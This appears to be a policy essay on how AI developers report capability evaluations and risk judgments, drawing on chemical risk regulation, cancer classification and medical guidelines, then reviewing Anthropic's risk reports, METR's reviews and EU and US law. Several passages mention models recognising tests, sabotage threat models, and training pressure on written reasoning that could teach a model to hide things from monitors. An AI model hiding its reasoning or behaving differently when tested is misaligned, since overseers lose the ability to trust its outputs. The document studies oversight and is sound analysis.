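Evaluators make a judgment about harm before they write the first question. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends designing tests around a threat model and the decision that the results will inform. In its example, a test of finding software flaws, the seemingly technical choice to turn off internet access makes the test less realistic because real attackers are usually online. According to the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), benchmark developers also face commercial and competitive pressures, which often lead them to put state-of-the-art performance ahead of broader social concerns.

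Ethics also rules out some tasks altogether. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials in their laboratory trial with novices, and nobody should repeat it with a dangerous virus to see whether the result changes. Even defenders of value-free science generally accept limits like this. But because of these limits, evaluators can only assume how well results from the test carry over to the real task.

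When a model scores badly, evaluators have to decide whether to stop or to try better prompts and tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition by which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A low score can't establish that the system lacks the capability, and the more harmful a missed capability would be, the longer it makes sense to keep testing. The success rate that counts as reliable also depends on the use. A 30% success rate would be far too low for accounting software but might be enough for an attacker who can try again unnoticed.

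Graders, like pathologists, have to classify borderline cases. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are clearly right, 35 are clearly wrong and 15 are borderline. It scores 50% under strict grading and 65% under lenient grading, so if the developer's threshold is 60%, the treatment of borderline answers determines whether the model crosses it. Reporting both scores solves most of the problem. OpenAI did something similar when it published GPT-6 Astra's scores with and without counting refusals as correct.

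When a report compares a model with human experts, a grader who is equally lenient with both will leave the gap between their scores about the same only if both give borderline answers equally often. Models may well give more answers that sound right and are hard to check. In that case, hiding the source of each answer from the grader wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the same leniency would still raise the model's score more.

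The choice of baseline depends on which attackers the evaluator is worried about. Mythos 5.1's virology score of 0.58 was about 2.6 times the expert average. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 5.1% without AI on what appears to be a version of the same test, so the model's score was about 11 times theirs. The comparison with experts is more useful to an evaluator worried about skilled teams than to one worried about amateurs, who will want the comparison with novices.

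Evaluators can disclose nearly all of these choices, except where the details are hazardous. But disclosing a choice doesn't always let readers find out what would have happened under a different one.

| Choice | What readers can change using the records | What needs new testing |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Leave some out or give them less weight | Any task that nobody ran |
| Elicitation | Recalculate the score for fewer attempts or a smaller budget | More attempts, better tools, further training |
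| Grading | Almost everything, if the evaluator kept the full answers | Little, unless the answers are incomplete |
| Baseline | Switch between the groups tested | Any other group; real attackers are unavailable |
| Cut-off for statistical significance | Apply a stricter or looser one to the published p-value | A larger study, to reduce misses and false alarms together |

Readers can more easily work out what a less thorough test would have found than what a more thorough one would have found. From a log of 64 attempts, they can estimate how often the model would succeed in one attempt or in ten, but they can't tell what it would have done with another month of work on the prompts. Outsiders usually can't do that work themselves, because few get access to a version without safeguards. If evaluators are unsure how much effort to put into drawing out a model's capabilities, it is therefore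 better to put in more and publish the intermediate results.

### How risk regulation handled the problem

US regulators faced a version of this problem with toxic chemicals. After bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress asked for a study of whether someone other than the regulators should assess the risks. The resulting National Research Council report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), distinguished risk assessment, which means estimating effects on health, from risk management, which means weighing those effects against economic, social and political concerns and choosing what to do.

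The committee recommended "a clear conceptual distinction" between the two but opposed giving them to separate organizations. It thought the basic problem was a lack of data, which reorganizing agencies wouldn't fix. It also thought separation would make it harder for assessors and decision-makers to talk to each other, and that assessments might not arrive when regulators needed them.

The committee drew this line in a different place from the one between capability findings and risk judgments. It counted estimates of how likely and severe harm would be as assessment, and left only the choice of what to do about the harm to management. Even within assessment, it listed many choices that science couldn't settle, including 25 in deciding whether a chemical is a hazard and 13 in relating the dose to the harm. For example, scientists used three mathematical models to estimate the dose of one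 chemical that would give cancer to one rat in a million, and got 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a 90-fold range.

The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" when they depended on how cautious to be. It recommended settling them in advance through uniform guidelines that allowed exceptions, and explaining them in written assessments. D. Warner North, a committee member, recalled in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the committee also wanted agencies to publish these assessments before making a decision. AI developers, by contrast, usually publish their system cards on the day of release.

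The committee's most useful point for AI testing may be its distinction between making cautious assumptions about every chemical and making them only about chemicals an agency already wants to regulate. Both policies involve values, but the selective one lets the desired decision determine the assessment. Similarly, a developer that counts refusals as correct answers for every model is being cautious. If it does so only for models it has already decided to restrict, its scores no longer provide independent support for that decision.

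The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that agencies were using risk assessment too narrowly. They treated the final description of a risk as a summary of completed science, a view the report called "seriously deficient". For example, the Environmental Protection Agency had spent $6 million reassessing dioxin, and its 96-page account of the risk drew on an estimated $1 billion of research, but it didn't resolve the scientific dispute. Even if it had, people deciding whether to allow a waste incinerator would also have needed to know about other chemicals and other illnesses, and some cared more about whether their community already had too many toxic sites.

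The dispute over Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, was similar. The government spent billions of dollars studying whether such sites might leak, while opponents asked why a state without nuclear power plants should take the waste. The government also had no convincing case that the country needed a permanent site yet. The committee concluded that accurate research isn't enough if it addresses the wrong questions, and that affected people should help decide from the start what to study.

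Concerns about harm should shape what evaluators test, but not how they measure the results. For example, a health ministry could reasonably ask evaluators to test novices instead of PhD biologists because it worries more about amateurs. That worry shouldn't affect how the evaluators count the novices who succeed.

The council returned to the subject in *Science and Decisions* (2009), partly because some assessments had taken more than a decade and didn't always help with the decisions at hand. It kept the distinction between assessment and management but wanted agencies to identify the available options before they designed an assessment. It also criticized "missing defaults", unstated assumptions such as that an unstudied chemical poses no risk. AI developers make the same mistake if they assume that untested routes to harm add no risk.

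### Labels for evidence and labels for danger

Problems can arise even when an organization keeps its categories separate, as the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) shows. IARC classifies substances and activities by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Its groups are "carcinogenic to humans" (Group 1), "probably carcinogenic" (2A), "possibly carcinogenic" (2B) and "not classifiable" (3). The groups don't indicate how much cancer something causes, which depends on its potency and on people's exposure.

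In October 2015 IARC placed processed meat in Group 1, which already included tobacco smoking and asbestos. Many news stories compared bacon to cigarettes. The World Health Organization explained that the grouping reflected the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, not how dangerous it is. It cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat, compared with about a million from tobacco.

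Although IARC had defined its terms clearly, many people still read a grade of evidence as a grade of risk. The wording probably contributed, because "carcinogenic to humans" sounds like a warning to anyone who eats bacon. The trial with rewritten cancer abstracts found that wording can influence even specialists. People also wanted to know how worried to be, and IARC's classification was the most prominent answer available.

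The World Health Organization released two assessments of the sweetener aspartame on the same day in July 2023. Its cancer agency, IARC, classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic", and a separate expert committee kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. An adult weighing 70 kilograms would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soda a day to exceed that limit, assuming no aspartame from other food. Anyone who read both assessments could tell that there was some evidence of a hazard and that ordinary consumption was within the limit.

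Labels such as OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's "CB-1 capabilities" can cause the same confusion. Developers can reduce it by stating their actual risk judgment next to the label and giving it a different name.

Medicine has a good model for this in GRADE, a system that many organizations use to write treatment guidelines. A panel of experts rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. It separately rates its recommendation as strong or weak, taking into account benefits, harms, costs and what patients value.

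The rating of the evidence and the rating of the recommendation often differ. A panel may strongly recommend vitamin K for someone on the blood thinner warfarin who has a brain hemorrhage, even though the evidence is weak, because waiting could be fatal. It may only weakly recommend a drug with excellent evidence of a small benefit, because many patients would reasonably decide that the benefit didn't justify the side effects.

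OpenAI's August announcement about Astra resembled the warfarin case because the company took firm precautions with only a few days of evidence. If it had rated its certainty as "low" and its recommendation to restrict the model as "strong", readers would have known that the response reflected the stakes more than the strength of the evidence.

GRADE ratings still involve judgment. A panel lowers its certainty rating if, for example, the studies are small or the participants differ from the patients who would get the treatment, and experts can disagree about how much these problems matter. When it rates evidence for a recommendation, the panel may also have to decide how large a benefit would be worth having, which is partly a question of values. But the panel gives a reason each time it lowers the rating, so a reader who thinks the participants were similar enough can reverse that step and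 keep the rest of the assessment.

Evaluators of AI models can realistically aim to make their judgments visible and, where possible, let others change them without repeating the measurement. This is close to what Rudner recommended. He thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about which value judgments they had made, rather than pretend they had made none. A reader who prefers stricter grading or a different baseline should be able to get a new result from the existing records. If she thinks the evaluators tested the wrong tasks, she will need a new test, and the evaluators should acknowledge that they can't answer her question with theirs.

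## Laying out the report

Readers must be able to find an evaluator's judgment before they can replace it with their own, so layout matters. OpenAI publishes one system card per model, with a determination for each domain it tracks. Anthropic publishes a card with each model and, every few months, a risk report covering all its models. The UK's AISI publishes test results without declaring a model safe. Researchers have proposed short standard forms, called evaluation cards and audit cards, that could accompany any of these.

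| Format | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| System card with a determination per domain | Whether the scores fit the label | How much risk remains, and whether safeguards kept working after release |
| System card plus periodic risk report | How safeguards and past mistakes affect the overall risk | Which test results a rating depends on |
| Evaluator's report without a safety verdict | What the model did, and under what conditions | What the evaluator thinks anyone should do |
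| Evaluation card | Whether two scores are comparable | Anything about harm |
| Audit card | Who did the testing, with what access and interests | Whether the results are right |

The single card is the most convenient layout. Anyone who doubted OpenAI's biology label for GPT-6 Astra could compare the scores with the thresholds in the same document. But a card describes the safeguards at release. If someone discovers months later that a filter was off, the capability determination stays the same, because it concerns only what the model can do.

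AISI has held this position since its early days. The UK government has described the institute as a source of evidence, not a regulator, and has said that its tests are not comprehensive safety assessments and do not aim to designate any system as safe. AISI still gives warnings, as it did about Claude Mythos Preview. Warning about some systems without declaring any safe is sensible, because tests can reveal an ability more easily than they can rule one out. The drawback is that readers may reach their own verdict, as journalists did about Mythos Preview.

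Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards in 2025 to record who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the reports they looked at left out important parts of this, such as conflicts of interest. Evaluation cards summarize the test in a similar way. Ruchira Dhar and colleagues proposed one version the same year to make results easier to reproduce, find and use in oversight. STREAM calls for more detail on chemical and biological tests than a one-page form could hold, so a card works best as a cover sheet. Neither kind of card is a good place to argue that a risk is acceptable.

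### Facts and analyses in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic tried out the risk report in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, as practice for possible future obligations. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the format a requirement in February 2026.

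In that version, Anthropic also changed its commitments. It had previously committed to safeguards that would keep its models' risk at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Under these recommendations, a developer whose model reaches a capability threshold should make a "strong argument" that the model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic admits that this approach has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

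Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, specifies the contents of a risk report under two main headings. The right-hand column gives the closest term used here.

| Heading | What Anthropic has to include | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| Factual information | How it chose its threat models, and what they are | Connecting assumptions |
| Factual information | Results of tests of each model's capabilities and behavior, and other evidence | Mostly capability findings |
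| Factual information | Safeguards in place, and how effective they are | Part measurement, part assumption |
| Risk analyses | Remaining risk for each threat model, and whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold | Risk judgment, determination |
| Risk analyses | Overall risk | Risk judgment |
| Risk analyses | Whether the benefits justify the risks, and why | Decision |

The determination rightly appears under "Risk analyses", because it requires judgment. The "Factual information" heading is too broad, because it covers threat models, which are theories about what attackers would do, and the effectiveness of safeguards, which depends partly on who tries to get past them. A reader who accepts everything under that heading has therefore already accepted many of the assumptions behind the determination.

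The risk-benefit determination is a valuable requirement because it makes a company defend a decision implicit in releasing any model, that the benefits are worth the risk. If the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, have to approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it.

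### How closely the reports follow it

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) predates version 3.4 of the policy, so it shows how the format works more than whether Anthropic complies. It has a chapter for each of four threat models. The chapters generally describe the threat, the model's capabilities and the safeguards before assessing the risk, which is close to the order the policy now requires.

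The summary, which is the part most people will read, mixes capability findings with risk judgments. Its table has separate rows for "Current usage and capabilities" and the overall rating, but the capabilities row contains more than findings and facts about usage.

| Threat model | What Anthropic put in the capabilities row | What kind of statement it is | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Staff use Claude Opus 4.6 heavily; Anthropic doesn't believe it has dangerous goals or deceives well enough to invalidate the evidence | A fact about usage and two judgments | Very low but not negligible |
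| Automated research | The model does long software tasks "to a high standard" but is far from automating research | A finding without a score, then a judgment | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | The model has high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge | A finding without a score | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | The model can't yet give uplift to well-resourced actors, or enough help to novices | A judgment | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

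Anthropic does write "we judge" in the last of these, but under a heading that suggests a description of the model.

The risk-benefit determination in the summary is a single sentence. Anthropic believes that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do several potentially beneficial things. The body has about four pages on the benefits but less than a page weighing them against the risks. The summary gives no level of risk at which the company would have failed the test.

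Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 14, 2026 covers the period to July 15. Its chapter on weapons keeps the earlier order of capabilities, safeguards and risk. The chapter on misalignment is now organized around eight claims, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", which in effect makes it a safety case. This structure makes the assumptions much easier to find and dispute, but a reader who wants only the test results has to gather them from under the claims.

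Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the claims one by one and rejects Claim 7, that the company's threat modeling is sufficient, because addressing eight listed routes to catastrophe doesn't address the unlisted ones. He also found an apparent inconsistency. Anthropic writes that its arguments probably still support a rating of "very low", but Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that the "very low" rating covers only misalignment that arises by accident. Either way, a reader could hardly have noticed the discrepancy if the chapter had given only scores and a verdict.

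The August report also includes estimates that readers can replace with their own. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given actor attempts an unprecedentedly dangerous biological weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the weapon is then used or escapes. Multiplying the high ends gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 per actor. The low ends give 1 in 200,000. The overall range he reports, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times as high at both ends, as it would be with ten such actors. Mowshowitz considers the 5% to 20% estimate far too low. A reader who agrees and doubles it also doubles the total, without having to dispute anything about the model.

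### The August ratings

Anthropic's ratings for misalignment changed more slowly than its wording. (February's "sabotage" chapter became "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August.)

| Document | Rating |
|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Risk report, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| Update for Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
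| Risk report, August 2026 | Low |

The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate document published alongside Mythos Preview. Readers could tell from it that the risk had gone up, even though the category was still "very low".

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the August increase. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the company raised the rating because it had become less certain, though it maintained that its own arguments probably still supported the lower one. Claude's review of the chapter, which Anthropic published with it, described the change as "genuinely contested inside the company". Choosing the higher rating was prudent, but the published argument leads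 to a different rating from the published verdict, and only a general appeal to uncertainty connects them.

The risk judgment for known weapons is the clearest example of one that changed while the capability findings stayed the same. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models, because a marker meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even an attacker with basic training.

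Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from exercises in which people were trying to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the others chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But it had missed this gap in one of its safeguards for eleven months, and it concluded that similar gaps were now more likely. It therefore revised the February rating from very low to low six months later, although Claude Opus 4.6's knowledge of biology had not changed. The February report had assumed that the filters covered everyone they needed to, and it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

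For automated research, commentators disagree on whether the rating changed. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes it as staying at "low" with less conviction. February's table had it at "very low", but just below the table Anthropic wrote that risks were "low" for all four threat models, so the post's claim has some basis. Risk can also be rated low when a model may have crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A report that merged the rating with the threshold finding could not express that position.

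### One document or two

Risk reports don't keep pace with releases. Anthropic has to publish one every three to six months, and the information in each can be up to 30 days old at publication. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out 18 days after the August report and 48 days after its coverage date. The policy partly addresses this by requiring a separate analysis when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has analyzed publicly. Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and a series of modest improvements might never trigger the requirement.

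Bad news about safeguards can also wait. The filter gap ended in April, and the report that disclosed it came out in August.

To assess the biological risk from Mythos 5.1, readers have to piece together the scores from the September card, the recent history of the filters from the August report and the definition of CB-1 from the scaling policy. Cyberattacks come under a fourth document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, and are not among the threat models in either risk report. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the framework also covers radiological and nuclear threats and harmful manipulation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that risk reports and system cards both describe threat models, test results and safeguards. This overlap means the documents can contradict each other.

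Each document that uses the term "absolute risk" needs to define it. In the February report, it means the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the July policy, it means the risk that remains after the company's own safeguards. A reader who compares "absolute risk" across the two might be comparing different quantities.

A more serious objection is that it is harder to hold a company to an overall judgment than to a fixed threshold. Anthropic introduced the reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the headline ratings are words, and Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. SaferAI's complaint that a risk described in words is consistent with almost any outcome applies here too.

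Thresholds can change, though. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but by August it covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new definition. They might well have met the old one. Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous without crossing one. He would still like companies to honor a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count.

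The filter gap is the best argument for a risk report. A capability threshold would not have caught it, because no test result had changed. A periodic report also gives a company a place to report failures that aren't tied to a particular release. In August, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models' written reasoning had accidentally influenced the training signal in some training episodes, from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Monitoring relies on this reasoning, and a model trained on how its reasoning looks may learn to hide things there.

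Having two documents also protects the findings, because a card can stay as it was on the day of release while the company changes its mind about the risk. The separation seems worth the trouble, provided that the company lists the findings each rating depends on and adds a dated note to a card when a later report changes what the card implies. Defining the ratings would help too. A company unwilling to attach probabilities to "low" could at least describe an event or a discovery that would move the rating to "medium".

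### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to separate capability findings from risk judgments. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" for each model that poses systemic risks. The report must describe the model, document how the developer analyzed and reduced the risks, and explain why the developer decided to proceed with the model.

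The Code treats the documentation and the explanation of why the risk is acceptable as separate items. The documentation includes evaluation results with a few random samples of inputs and outputs, as well as assumptions about how people will use the model. The explanation must justify accepting the remaining risk and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer that followed this closely would produce something close to findings, assumptions, a judgment and a rule for revising it. However, the Code doesn't forbid mixing them within a paragraph. The full report goes to the AI Office, while the public may get only a summary.

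California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may put all this in a system card. The law doesn't require them to report test scores separately from conclusions, so a company could arguably comply with a short statement that it had assessed biological risk and found it low.

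SB 53 gives developers a reason to separate capability findings from risk judgments. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can much more easily defend a risk judgment that turns out to be wrong if readers can see what facts it had and what assumptions it made at the time.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk, as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic uses the term in its risk reports for much worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and covers the statutory definition in separate documents. A "low" rating in one of those risk reports therefore doesn't cover the risk that SB 53 regulates.

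Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have done more for capability findings, because it required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Legislators and the governor then agreed on amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, which has no such requirement.

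### One passage in five fields

A simple record for each threat model can work better for a developer than any of these rules. The record has separate fields for the finding, the test conditions, the connecting assumptions, the risk judgment and the decision. Each field has an author, a date and a rule for revising it.

In the column on known weapons in February's summary table, Anthropic wrote under capabilities that "Evaluations show Claude Opus 4.6 has high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge". Below that, it listed safeguards and then gave the rating "Very low but not negligible". The record that follows shows how the same material could have looked on August 14, after the correction. The February passage has no score, so the finding comes from the April card for Mythos Preview. The assumptions are reconstructed from the safeguards Anthropic listed, and the division of work among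 teams is a suggestion.

| Field | Entry | Author | Date | When to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Ten PhD-level biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, out of 18 possible, in a protocol for recovering a virus | Evaluation team | April 2026 | Only to correct an error; a new test gets a new entry |
| Test conditions | 16 hours over three days; written work only; participants had no weapons expertise | Evaluation team | April 2026 | Only to correct an error or add a missing detail |
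| Connecting assumptions | The model might help a novice make a known weapon. Few attackers can get past the filters. The filters cover everyone except vetted users (*false for contractor platforms until April 2026*) | Threat-modeling and safeguards teams | February 2026; corrected August 14 | Within a week of learning that a safeguard has failed, or when a new study contradicts an assumption |
| Risk judgment | The catastrophic risk in February was low (*first published as very low but not negligible*) | Authors of the risk report | February 2026; revised August 14 | Whenever a finding or an assumption changes |
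| Decision | Keep the model on general release with its existing filters | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | February 2026 | Whenever the risk judgment changes |

The evaluation team's entries contain nothing about safety, and the gap didn't affect them. A reader can quickly see that the rating changed because of the filters. Someone who thinks the gap was harmless can undo that one correction and return to the original rating. The dates also show that Anthropic published the finding after the original judgment, so the finding can't have been part of the published case for that judgment.

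In practice, the test conditions would also need to include the exact model version, the safeguards active during the trial and the full grading criteria. A real record would list several findings, each with its own conditions, because one trial would be weak evidence for a whole threat model.

Writing the assumption about filters on a separate line might have exposed the gap earlier. Somebody would have had to sign a statement that the filters covered everyone except vetted users, and might have looked for exceptions. They might still have missed the gap, since the same fault had switched off the logs.

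Most people will see only the summary, so each sentence has to make sense if somebody quotes it alone. Naming who did what, with a different verb for each field, does most of the work:

> In a 16-hour written test reported in April 2026, ten biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures in a virus protocol. In February, Anthropic had assumed that its filters covered everyone except vetted users, but this was false for its contractor platforms. In August, it revised its published judgment of the catastrophic risk in February from very low to low. It had decided in February to keep the model on general release with filters.

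A journalist who quotes only the first sentence reports a test result, and one who quotes only the third reports Anthropic's dated opinion. Neither can present "low" as a property of the model, because the word and the score are in separate sentences.

The format makes a long report longer, since every threat model needs five fields, and no list of assumptions is ever complete. A developer could also fill in the fields and still choose only reassuring findings. The revision rules should require a review of the judgment and the decision whenever a finding or an assumption changes, but they should never let anyone edit a finding because the decision changed. If a company wants to release a model despite an inconvenient score, it can run another test or argue that the score matters less than people think, but the original entry stays in the record.

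## Having the findings and the judgment checked independently

A record with separate fields lets different people check different entries. A reviewer checks a capability finding by rerunning the test or auditing the records behind it, and checks a risk judgment by deciding whether the conclusion follows from the findings and the connecting assumptions. A virologist with no opinion about terrorists could check the finding, and someone good at spotting flaws in arguments could check the judgment without using the model.

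| Task | What the reviewer needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a test | The model version tested, with and without safeguards; the questions, tools and settings | 18 days for SecureBio's pre-release assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Audit the records | Full answers, grading criteria, any follow-up with participants | Depends on the volume, but a random sample is often enough |
| Test the judgment | The whole argument, including withheld passages, and someone at the developer who answers questions | Three to ten weeks for METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports |

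The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outsiders can help assess both a model's capabilities and its safeguards by confirming a developer's claims and bringing independent methods. Most outsiders have only the published documents, though, so they can check the judgment but have to take the measurements on trust.

### METR's three reviews

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments, with access to private material. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) covers the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers one chapter of the February risk report.

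For each main claim, METR separately rates the information, the reasoning and how much it agrees. In March it rated 15 claims. It flagged significant problems with the reasoning behind eight and none with the information, yet it agreed or mostly agreed with 14. The information rating covers whether the developer explained its evidence clearly and could easily have shared more, so weak evidence can still rate well.

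The table sorts the main disagreements by whether they concern the evidence or the inference from it, so it doesn't always follow METR's labels.

| Review | About the evidence | About the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic didn't explain how it had judged the complexity of some harmful actions; the model might have recognized tests of its behavior | A key claim about "complex tasks" didn't specify which tasks; the report didn't make clear which evidence was critical |
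| March 2026 | A survey of 16 staff was too weak to put an upper limit on the model's abilities; test recognition was again a concern | Anthropic made few falsifiable claims about what a model would need to be able to do to cause the harm |
| May 2026 | The survey's lowest answer was "<50% chance"; Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no | AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it; Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other risky fields |

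All three times, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating of the risk.

The published reviews understate how much the review process changed Anthropic's reports, because Anthropic revised them along the way. An earlier draft of the October review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. In one case, Anthropic first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

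Reviewers also learn things readers don't. During the March review, Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments behind one reported score had methodological problems, and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

### One survey, checked twice

An audit can find things that a check of the reasoning can't, as the staff survey shows. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven chose "unlikely", three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

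In March, METR objected that this summary left out the first answers, but it accepted that all five people had changed their minds. By May, it had the list of questions and some details of the follow-up, and Anthropic had told it that one of the five never directly answered. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original May review, then dropped it from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. Readers could not have found this small error from the argument alone.

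The answer options were a bigger problem. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% would both have ticked "unlikely", so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage. It also objected that staff could tell from the survey's title and framing that the company was trying to rule something out.

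Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If anyone had misread the question and given an answer that implied too little risk, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on those five people, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

A checkable version of the finding would be: "Of 16 staff, 11 first put the chance below 50% and five gave higher answers. After we followed up with those five, four put it below 50% and one did not answer directly." A reader could accept this finding and still reject the rating of "very low".

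METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of research. Much of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic published its rating. METR's agreement therefore supports the claim that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of this kind, but offers little support for the way Anthropic reached that conclusion in February.

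### Agreeing with the verdict and disputing the evidence

A September review of Claude Mythos 5.1 by a group called MCNAIR makes the same separation using only public documents. Anthropic had concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. MCNAIR agreed that it probably didn't, but criticized most of the support for that conclusion.

One complaint was that the determination relied too heavily on slow, subjective tests with very few experts. MCNAIR also thought Anthropic might not have brought out the model's full ability on a task that involves modeling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). MCNAIR estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.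 The gap seems larger at MCNAIR's own prices, before counting the processor. At $150 to $250 an hour, the human time was worth $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the $50 it gives for the tokens.

That is a good reason to publish scores at several budgets, but not necessarily to change the determination, since Anthropic has described an RNA design test as necessary but insufficient for CB-2.

MCNAIR was most concerned about the lack of outside checking. Anthropic had given a near-final version of the model to third parties to assess other risks, such as the model acting autonomously, but disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. There may have been one that Anthropic didn't mention, but readers couldn't have used it.

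| Part of the case | MCNAIR's position | How another reader could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Expert tests | Too few experts | A few world-class specialists may be enough |
| RNA task | Possibly under-elicited | The budget was fair, or doesn't matter to the threshold |
| Determination | Probably correct | A 5% chance of being wrong is too high, so treat the model as above CB-2 |
| Outside assessment | Needed for major releases | Needed only when a model is close to the threshold |

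A reader could take the position in the second column on the determination and the position in the third column on everything else, or the reverse. She could accept every test result and still hold the position in the last column on the determination, because she thinks a miss would be much worse than a false alarm.

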